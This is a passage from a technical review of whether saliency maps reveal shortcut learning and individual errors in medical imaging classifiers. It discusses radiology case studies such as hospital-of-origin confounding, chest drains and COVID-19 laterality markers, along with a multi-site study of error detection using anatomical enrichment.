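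Using a map to discover a shortcut is much harder. The overseer has to look at an image that contains the cue, the map has to highlight it, and the overseer has to recognize it as something the model should not use. The first condition can easily fail. A random sample of ten images has an 89% chance of including at least one with the cue if 20% of all images contain it, but only an 18% chance if 2% do.

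A saliency map may sometimes point to a cue's usual location even when the cue is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". When the square was present, the peak of the Grad-CAM map always fell on that corner. When it was absent, the peak still fell there 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. An unexplained peak in an empty corner would be a useful clue to a shortcut. But this was a small textbook demonstration in which the square never moved, and a hospital's tags may vary in position.

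A false alarm matters less when a saliency map is used to look for possible shortcuts than when it is the final evidence. If a map highlights a tag that the model doesn't use, an overseer can add and remove the tag on a few hundred images and find that it doesn't affect the output. But if a map shows nothing unusual, as with the blurred backgrounds, it gives the overseer no reason to run such a test.

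## Shortcuts found in real radiology models, and how they were found

Researchers have also found shortcuts in models trained on ordinary hospital images without planted cues. The first sign was usually a drop in accuracy at another hospital or something the model's errors had in common, and seldom a saliency map. The COVID-19 models of 2020 are the strongest example in favor of saliency maps, because researchers used the maps to decide which cues to test.

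### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used a third collection, from Indiana University's network of hospitals, only for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

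A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images pooled from both. Its AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on Indiana images. In the pooled data, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH. The pooled score can therefore exceed both separate scores, because ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images also raises it. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, and its AUROC was 0.861.

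They then varied how strongly hospital was associated with pneumonia. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment, which did not require a saliency map, is strong evidence that the network used the source of the image.

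The maps in this study come from a different network, which the team trained to identify the hospital where an image was taken. The network was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its maps showed strong contributions from the corners, where technicians place a metal laterality marker, but many other regions also indicated the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 36 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

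Later papers have blurred the distinction between the two networks. For example, Muhumuza and Kalenzi cite the study as showing that pneumonia classifiers used such markers as shortcuts. The maps show that a pneumonia network *could* have used the markers, but nobody made maps of the pneumonia network to see whether it did.

Mount Sinai's own images contained another cue. A network could tell portable radiographs taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and the hospital's archive stored images from those machines with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Inversion affects every pixel, so a heatmap cannot show it as a distinct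 region.

### Hip fractures and the scanner

Several of the same researchers studied hip fractures in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). About 3% of their 23,557 radiographs showed a fracture. Their image model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. From the same images, models could identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. Hospital variables such as these predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUROC of 0.89.

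To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with a non-fracture image from a similar patient. They made the matching stricter in stages.

| How they chose images without a fracture | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex, as nearly as possible | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
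| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With the strictest matching, the model did no better than chance. It had evidently been detecting patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the scan, and had learned almost nothing about fractures. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

The model's design made a shortcut especially likely. The researchers took features from a network trained on photographs, compressed them to ten numbers per radiograph and fitted a simple regression. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, so the model had little chance of learning to detect a fine crack in a bone. When the team applied similar matching, with fewer variables available, to a fracture model by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model had twice as many training images and cropped each one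 to the hip joint. The Mount Sinai result shows how completely a model can depend on shortcuts, but it is not typical of fracture models.

Shortcuts of this kind can mislead a doctor even when the model's score is accurate. If the score already reflects a patient's recent fall, a doctor who knows about the fall may raise the estimated risk further and so count the same evidence twice.

### Chest drains

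Chest drains predict the label "pneumothorax" because doctors use them to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist discovered the effect in a widely used type of network by looking through its errors and noticing that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

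The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had already been treated with a drain. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically. They clustered the images by the network's internal features and compared the clusters with the most and fewest errors. Among pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. The method found little on limb radiographs, where it failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest. Even when the method works, someone has to look at the clusters and recognize what their images share.

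A gap in AUROC does not prove that the network used the drain, since pneumothoraces that need a drain may also be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence, because its pneumothorax models gave higher scores to images with a drain whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax cannot easily explain that. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same pattern in another test of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, which did poorly on pneumothoraces without drains and improved as the share of cases with drains rose.

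Saliency maps can confirm this shortcut, as in the false alarm from Wienholt and colleagues' study, where all four methods highlighted the chest tube. But the maps might not have led anyone to discover it. In a correctly diagnosed case, the chest tube lies close to the air it removes, so a coarse heatmap could easily cover both and look like a sensible explanation.

### COVID-19 and the marker swap

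Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. They had typically taken all the positive images from one source and all the negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as marker style or patient position, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design. Their first dataset combined 408 positive radiographs, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative radiographs from one region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

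| Training data | AUROC on new images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the networks lost at least half of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning such cues, but these did no better on the other dataset. They then checked whether the gap arose because some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs of disease, but it remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs. The networks had probably learned features specific to their data sources, but the team could not identify those features from the AUROCs.

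For this the team turned to saliency maps. They used Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images $x'$, drawn from a set $D$, instead of relying on a single black one:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ was the set of COVID-negative training images, so a map shows which pixels account for the difference between the network's output for one radiograph and its average output for those images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the images from published papers. On one COVID-positive radiograph, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

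The team then used a second method that did not depend on gradients. They trained two generative networks, one to make negative radiographs look positive and the other to do the reverse. To discourage needless changes, they required that converting an image and then converting it back return the original. The resulting counterfactual images show what a patient's radiograph might look like had it come from the other group. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

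These images show what differs between the two groups, whether or not a classifier uses it. When the team gave them to the COVID-19 networks, the predictions reliably switched to the new class, so the networks must have relied mainly on features the generators had changed. But the generators had changed the lungs and the markers together, so the switch does not show which mattered.

The team distinguished the two by manually swapping the laterality markers of a positive and a negative radiograph, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. In a separate test, they moved a patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where the saliency maps had suggested their presence affected the network's output. The network's output is in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

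| Change to the image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | From 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | From about 1 in a million to just under 50% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | From about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% |

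Pasting anything into a radiograph might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score by more.

Swapping the markers proved that the network relied on them, because only this step changed the marker alone and measured the effect. Before that, the poor external results had shown that something was wrong, the saliency maps had supplied candidates, and the generated images had made those candidates more plausible. The figures come from one pair of radiographs, so they do not establish how much the marker mattered on average. The positive image also kept a probability of 98.8% with the wrong marker, so the network had plenty of other evidence for its answer, whether valid or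 not.

Without the saliency maps, the team might not have thought of the shoulders. The markers were easier to find, because averaging all the images from each source made the differences in markers and borders visible to the naked eye. An average image can't show which differences the network uses, but it is an easy way to find candidates for a swap.

The maps were also useful only when many were examined. A clinician who saw one map with highlighted lungs would have had no reason to worry. Joseph Janizek, one of the lead researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of radiographs and that the problems become clear only over many.

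DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in the clinic. They also warn that testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that exists there too. Networks trained to recognize the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam reached AUROCs of at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. If men at both hospitals are more likely to have COVID-19, a model that uses sex as a shortcut will do well at both.

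Their results support requiring audits that include experiments like the marker swap. They give less support to requiring only that a model come with saliency maps, since the team needed many maps, a suspicion about the data and an intervention to reach a firm conclusion. Alex DeGrave thought the models were rarely or never used clinically, though at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

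### Race and diet

Some information in a radiograph has no specific location that a saliency map could mark. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists generally believe this cannot be done from an image. On chest radiographs from other hospitals, the networks' AUROCs were well above 0.9. The networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and radiographs of the hand and neck.

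The team tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, barely affected the networks' performance. The networks could still predict race when the team filtered out so much of the image that radiologists could not tell it was an X-ray. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

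Saliency maps did not help either. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher, and no region was consistently important. The maps may still be faithful. If the information is spread throughout the image, a faithful map will be diffuse or vary from patient to patient, and an overseer will learn nothing useful from it.

The team had trained these networks to predict race, so they were not taking a shortcut. The danger is that a diagnostic model could use race without anyone noticing. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that existing models do, based on earlier findings that diagnostic accuracy differs between racial groups, but their experiments did not test this. A network can contain such information without basing its diagnosis on it, as Achara and colleagues' comparison of networks showed for sex.

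The result also may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports much weaker predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos. These predictions generalized poorly between institutions, and the study attributes them to known differences between the patient groups.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose questions that a radiograph should not be able to answer. They trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health, where the study originated, they also trained them to predict whether patients drank beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language used about AI, describes the accuracy as moderate and the accompanying saliency maps as spurious.

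A knee X-ray doesn't show whether someone eats beans, so the network presumably picked up characteristics that go with diet, such as age, sex or where the patient lived. The task was absurd enough that readers could suspect a shortcut without a saliency map. The maps still highlighted parts of the image, as they would for any model. If the task had been a more sensible diagnosis, a reader might have taken the same highlights as confirmation that the model had found real signs of disease.

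### Newer ways of looking

Recent work extends the idea behind the marker swap to changes that are hard to make by hand. *RoentMod* adds a chosen disease to a real radiograph and is meant to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. Two radiology readers rated 93% of 800 edited images as realistic, though they saw no real images for comparison.

The developers took radiographs without findings, added one finding at a time and recorded how four existing models scored all the others. If a model scores each finding only on the evidence for it, adding a lung mass should not raise the score for a hernia. In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for the rest. Adding a lung mass affected every score even in Ark+, a large general-purpose model that otherwise showed the least sign of shortcuts. The models may have learned that patients with one abnormality tend to have others,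 which is true of hospital patients but is weak evidence about any particular patient.

However, when the developers asked for some other disease, the generator also enlarged the heart in at least 35% of images, so some of the higher scores may have been correct. DeGrave and colleagues could compare their swap with random patches. A similar control here would be to run images through the generator without adding a disease.

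When the developers trained a new model on both real and edited images, most of the unwanted effects disappeared. But the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present. It had apparently learned an opposite shortcut, because each edited image contained only one added disease.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model trained on chest radiographs and the text of medical reports. At successive depths of the network, they attached 17 linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal features as input. They trained each probe to predict pneumothorax while keeping the network fixed. Earlier experiments with planted cues had suggested that a cue in one place, such as a drain, affects the probes' confidence in late layers, while a cue spread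 across the image affects it in early layers.

The probes' confidence did diverge late, from the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was also higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues take the pattern as a sign of a shortcut, but it is weak evidence because images with and without the disease separated at the same depth. The probes may have been responding to the disease rather than the drain. The final AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

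Poor labels may have hidden part of the difference, since any comparison of images with and without a cue depends on knowing which images contain it. The drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax came from another network, and when the researchers checked five images labelled as having no drain, they found a drain in three. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which also uses drains as its test case, deals with this problem by discarding every image on which its drain classifier was uncertain.

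In an October 2026 study, Muhumuza and Kalenzi traced a possible shortcut to a single attention head. The head focused on corner text in their first set of images and in 79% of 200 NIH radiographs, and two other transformers had similar heads. To check whether the text was responsible, they painted over it with texture from the surrounding area. The head's attention to the lungs then rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and did not change in the others. The researchers had first tried a plain grey patch, but that also attracted the head's attention.

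This establishes that text draws the head's attention, but disabling the head gave no sign that text affects the diagnosis. The head existed before the network had seen any radiographs, and training on them hardly changed it. It may be a general detector of high contrast in corners. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that such audits find faults that tests of a model's output miss, but a component with no measurable effect on the output is not yet a fault.

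Like saliency maps, both internal methods only suggest what a model might be using, and proving it requires an intervention. They may still detect different things. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, so searching their internal features may miss differences in how a machine acquired an image. It analyses the spatial frequencies in the images instead.

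### Shortcuts that nobody found

Case reports cannot show how often saliency maps reveal a shortcut, because they leave out the shortcuts that nobody found. Suppose 100 models each rely on a shortcut, and researchers find ten of the shortcuts with saliency maps and ten by other means. Saliency maps would account for half of the published cases but would have revealed only a tenth of the shortcuts. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting shortcuts themselves, but only for the cues they choose to plant.

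False alarms also tend to go unrecorded, because a team that sees a highlighted marker, swaps it and finds no effect has little to publish. Suspicions are easier to find in print. For example, *Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning* reports that Grad-CAM occasionally highlighted irrelevant text for a model that checks the position of feeding tubes. The developers thought the text might be influencing the model, and swapping it could show whether it was.

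The missing cases matter most where developers have used saliency maps to rule out shortcuts. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* reports that only a few of its pneumonia model's Grad-CAM maps highlighted areas outside the chest, and concludes that marks outside the lungs were not decisive. That may well be true of the marks, but the inverted colours at Mount Sinai affected the lungs as much as the corners, and a network could use a cue like that while its maps highlighted only the chest. If the pneumonia model used such a shortcut and its developers missed it, the model would appear in the literature as a success.

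In the hip fracture and chest drain cases, the researchers found the shortcut without trying saliency maps, so we do not know whether maps would have revealed it. The known cases therefore do not show that maps are worse than other methods at finding shortcuts.

| Study | Cue | Main result | How the researchers found or tested it | Role of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues, pneumonia | Hospital of origin | AUROC 0.931 on pooled images, 0.815 at a new hospital | Tests at other hospitals; varying the pneumonia rates | Illustrated the cue, but in a separate network that named the hospital |
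| Badgeley and colleagues, hip fracture | Scanner, other hospital variables and patient traits | AUROC 0.77 with random comparison images, 0.52 with matched ones | Matching | None |
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, pneumothorax | Chest drain | AUROC 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without | A radiologist's review of errors | None in the discovery; later maps highlighted a tube |
| DeGrave and colleagues, COVID-19 | Laterality markers, patient position | AUROC 0.992 and 0.995 internally, 0.76 and 0.70 externally | External tests raised the suspicion; swaps proved reliance | Suggested which cues to test |
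| Gichoya and colleagues, race | None that they could locate | AUROC 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays; at least 0.67 with highlighted regions covered | Trained networks to predict race directly | Missed it: no consistent region |
| Hill and colleagues, diet from knee X-rays | Probably patient characteristics that go with diet | Moderate accuracy on an implausible task | Chose a task that the image should not support | Highlighted regions anyway, with no valid explanation to give |

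## Whether saliency maps reveal individual errors at a new hospital

DeGrave and colleagues needed many radiographs and a series of experiments to expose the shortcuts in their COVID-19 models. A clinician using a model has a single prediction, does not know the right answer, and wants to know whether the prediction is probably wrong. Researchers call this task failure detection. A saliency map could help with it even if the map does not accurately show what the model used, as long as maps of wrong predictions tend to look odder than maps of right ones.

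A model's own confidence can also help identify its errors, and it takes little computation. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat the simplest one, the probability the network gives to its chosen class. So a saliency map is only useful for catching errors if it adds information that this probability doesn't provide.

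### Two models at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this directly. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on 76,491 radiographs from the NIH. They then ran both models on 21,834 radiographs of other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, judging up to 12 findings per radiograph. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the other images.

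A model flags a finding when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which the researchers tuned on NIH images. The decision margin is the distance between the two in log odds:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, the margin is 1.39 and the model flags the finding. A margin close to zero means the probability is near the threshold, so the size of the margin serves as a measure of confidence.

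Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the model and the site. The thresholds also transferred badly. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected only one of 121 cases of edema, although it ranked radiographs for edema with an AUROC of 0.83. Each model's mix of errors changed from one hospital to another, which is when a warning about individual cases would be most useful.

### Anatomical enrichment

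Chapagai and colleagues reduced each saliency map to one number, its anatomical enrichment. Software outlined the lungs and heart on every radiograph and joined them into a single chest region with a narrow border. Enrichment is then

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest region fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, enrichment is 90/60, or 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

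The team wrote down three hypotheses before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | DenseNet-121 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital | Supported for 5 of 6 findings at Stanford and 4 of 10 in Hanoi | Not supported; maps shifted in both directions |
| False flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags | Supported only in Hanoi | Supported only at the NIH, and weakly |
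| Adding enrichment to confidence improves error detection at a new hospital | Not supported | Not supported |

The next table gives the AUROCs for telling correct flags from false ones. "Confidence" combines the margin with how little the model's output changes when the radiograph is mirrored. The researchers fitted this combination on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without.

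| Model and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Confidence | Confidence and enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

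For DenseNet-121, enrichment detected errors no better than chance at the NIH and Stanford. In Hanoi it gave some information about errors, but less than the margin did. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment for either model at any site. In Hanoi, adding it clearly worsened error detection for DenseNet-121.

Most false flags came with sensible-looking maps. DenseNet-121's flags had a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether they were right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of the flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than an even spread of heat. An overseer who stepped in only when the heat was concentrated outside the chest would almost never have intervened.

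The maps did poorly on localization too. On 520 findings at Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's hit rate over all annotated findings was 32.7%. At Stanford, the transformer's maps hit 15.1% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 36.8% of all annotated findings. Grad-CAM explained the transformer badly, so the researchers relied mainly on LIME and SHAP for it. Enrichment calculated from the LIME and SHAP maps was also close to chance at every site.

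### How far to trust a flag in Hanoi

DenseNet-121 raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 656 were false. If the hospital accepts half of the flags and sends the other 580 to a radiologist, the number of false flags it accepts depends on how it chooses which half to accept.

| Flags the hospital accepts | False flags among the 580 | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 328 | 56.6% |
| The half with the most concentrated maps | 292 | 50.3% |
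| The half with the largest margins | 244 | 42.1% |

The estimated chance that a flag is false falls from about 57% to 50% if its map is in the more concentrated half, and to 42% if its margin is in the larger half. Even a 42% chance of error is a poor basis for accepting a diagnosis unchecked. Using the margin to choose which flags to review also sends 168 correct flags to the radiologist.

At the NIH, the half with the most concentrated maps had a slightly higher share of false flags than no selection, 64.8% compared with 63.6%. Choosing by margin lowered that share at every site and for both models, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

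### The map as a rearranged score

For networks like DenseNet-121, part of the explanation is algebraic. The network averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over the $Z$ cells, multiplies the average by an output weight $w_k$, and adds up the results and a constant $b$. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that swapping the order of the two sums turns the class score into a sum over places in the image:

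$$S = b + \sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Big) = b + \sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z}A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The last bracket is the value of the class activation map in cell $(i,j)$, up to a constant factor that does not affect the picture. The gradient of the score is $w_k/Z$ in every cell of feature map $k$, so Grad-CAM produces the same values and then sets the negative ones to zero.

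The 2×2 example from the first section illustrates the identity. Dividing the output weights of 2 and 6 by the number of cells, four, gives the Grad-CAM weights of 0.5 and 1.5 used there. The two feature maps have averages of 1 and 0.5, so with $b = 0$ the score is $2 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 5$. The Grad-CAM map's cells are 2, 0, 0 and 3, which also sum to 5.

The total heat in such a map is therefore the same as the score, apart from the constant and any negative cells. The strength of the map adds no evidence beyond the probability, but the position of the heat is new information. If the marker's activation moved to a different cell, the map would change while the score stayed at 5.

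Enrichment measures position, so it could have given the overseer information that the score did not. For flagged findings it was almost unrelated to the margin, with rank correlations of at most 0.15 in either direction, but it was also only weakly related to whether the flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. The transformer gave the same overall result without averaging its feature maps in this way, so the algebra can't be the whole explanation.

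### Why the relation changed between hospitals

When the researchers fitted the combined detector for DenseNet-121 on the NIH data, enrichment received a weight of −0.071, so a concentrated map counted slightly against a flag. When they fitted it on the Hanoi data, the weight was +0.348, so a concentrated map counted in favor of one. A hospital in Hanoi that installed the detector as calibrated at the NIH would therefore have used enrichment in the wrong direction.

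Calling this a reversal slightly overstates the result, because enrichment alone was indistinguishable from chance in the NIH half of the comparison. The same network's LIME maps showed a clearer reversal, with enrichment scores of 0.411 at Stanford, significantly below chance, and 0.600 in Hanoi.

Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings that the model flagged. Within individual findings, the median AUROC of DenseNet-121's enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so there was almost no relation at either site to reverse. Infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadowing in the lung, shows how a relation can still appear when flags for all findings are pooled. Its maps were among the most diffuse. DenseNet-121 flagged it 195 times in Hanoi, but only 58 radiographs there showed it, so at least 137 of those flags were false. In the pooled flags, this makes diffuse maps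 look like a warning sign, even if the maps don't help distinguish false infiltration flags from correct ones. At the NIH, infiltration was the most common of the 12 findings, so far more of its flags could be correct.

A hospital could estimate the relation from its own labelled cases, but in Hanoi this hardly improved the flags. Refitting the detector with enrichment gained 0.009 for DenseNet-121, with a confidence interval that included zero. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labelled cases to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores instead. That seems right, given how badly the thresholds transferred to Stanford.

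### Findings the model missed

The maps did contain information about findings that the model had not flagged. DenseNet-121 was more likely to have missed something when its map was concentrated on the chest, the opposite of what a reader would expect. Enrichment scored 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, all well below chance. Reversing the score would give 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779. At Stanford, the reversed score would be as good as the margin, which scored 0.697.

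These were probably near misses, where the model had found real evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, but when the detector was refitted with local labels, adding enrichment still improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet-121. These are the study's best results for saliency maps, but they depended on refitting, because DenseNet-121's enrichment had almost no weight for unflagged findings in the detector fitted at the NIH.

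### Attention to the chest and attention to the lesion

Enrichment measures how much a map highlights the chest, not the lesion. A map that highlights the healthy lung or a chest drain can score as well as one that highlights the tumour in the other lung, so a finer measure might do better.

Evidence on finer measures is mixed. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three models with radiologists' boxes on radiographs from the same Vietnamese collection. When a model predicted the wrong disease, its map still highlighted real abnormalities more than expected by chance. They conclude that overlap with a box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. But in the mammography study *LENS*, the map hit the lesion far more often when the prediction was right. Measuring this overlap requires an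 expert to mark the disease first, and the overseer can then tell whether the model was right without the map.

Nobody read the maps in Chapagai and colleagues' study. A radiologist might notice that the highlighted patch is an ordinary blood vessel, which cannot be determined from enrichment. The study also covers only two classifiers, both trained on data from one hospital. Some of the "false" flags at the NIH were probably real findings missing from the labels, which were extracted from reports. This labeling problem does not affect the results from Stanford and Hanoi.

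### Handing cases to a human

The quality of a model's explanation can also help determine which cases to leave to a person. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*. They made a Grad-CAM map for every possible diagnosis of a skin lesion, combined the maps, and measured how much of the lesion and how much of the surrounding skin the combined map covered. A second classifier used these two measures and the model's probabilities to either accept the diagnosis or refer the case to a person. On artificially blurred images, it accepted about 90% of the correct diagnoses in most settings and usually flagged more than three quarters of the wrong ones.

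The maps may have contributed little to the second classifier's performance. Paxton and colleagues did not test a version of it that received only the probabilities. For a transformer on one of their two datasets, the maps' coverage of the lesion was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation −0.12), yet the second classifier did at least as well there as in any other setting. Its performance in that case probably came mostly from the probabilities.

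*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported a gain in the radiologists' own accuracy, so it does not show whether a saliency map can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that a model using a shortcut can be confident and correct for the wrong reason, and a rule that checks only confidence will let such predictions through. This is a good argument for deferring predictions based on their explanations, whether or not doing so improves accuracy. The paper's system, REX, learns to withhold a prediction when its explanation is poor. On five tabular datasets, it separated poor explanations from good ones with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.99. On the sleep dataset, using confidence instead gave an AUROC of only 0.24, so the more confident predictions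 tended to have the worse explanations.

Some of REX's success follows from how the researchers set up the test. They labelled an explanation as poor if it was among the least faithful or least stable, or if it failed a simulated human judgement of plausibility. REX received two of the measures behind these labels, faithfulness and stability, as inputs. The researchers also did not test whether the withheld predictions were wrong.

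Other measures added to a model's confidence have had the same difficulty as enrichment. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) found that a trust score for brain tumour predictions did not consistently improve on the classifier's own uncertainty. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) proposes flagging chest radiographs whose results change when software slightly alters the image, on the grounds that networks are often confident and wrong.

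Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, worked out why that kind of check tends to add little. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the network's two highest class scores and $\Delta$ the change in all its scores when the image changes. The predicted class can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

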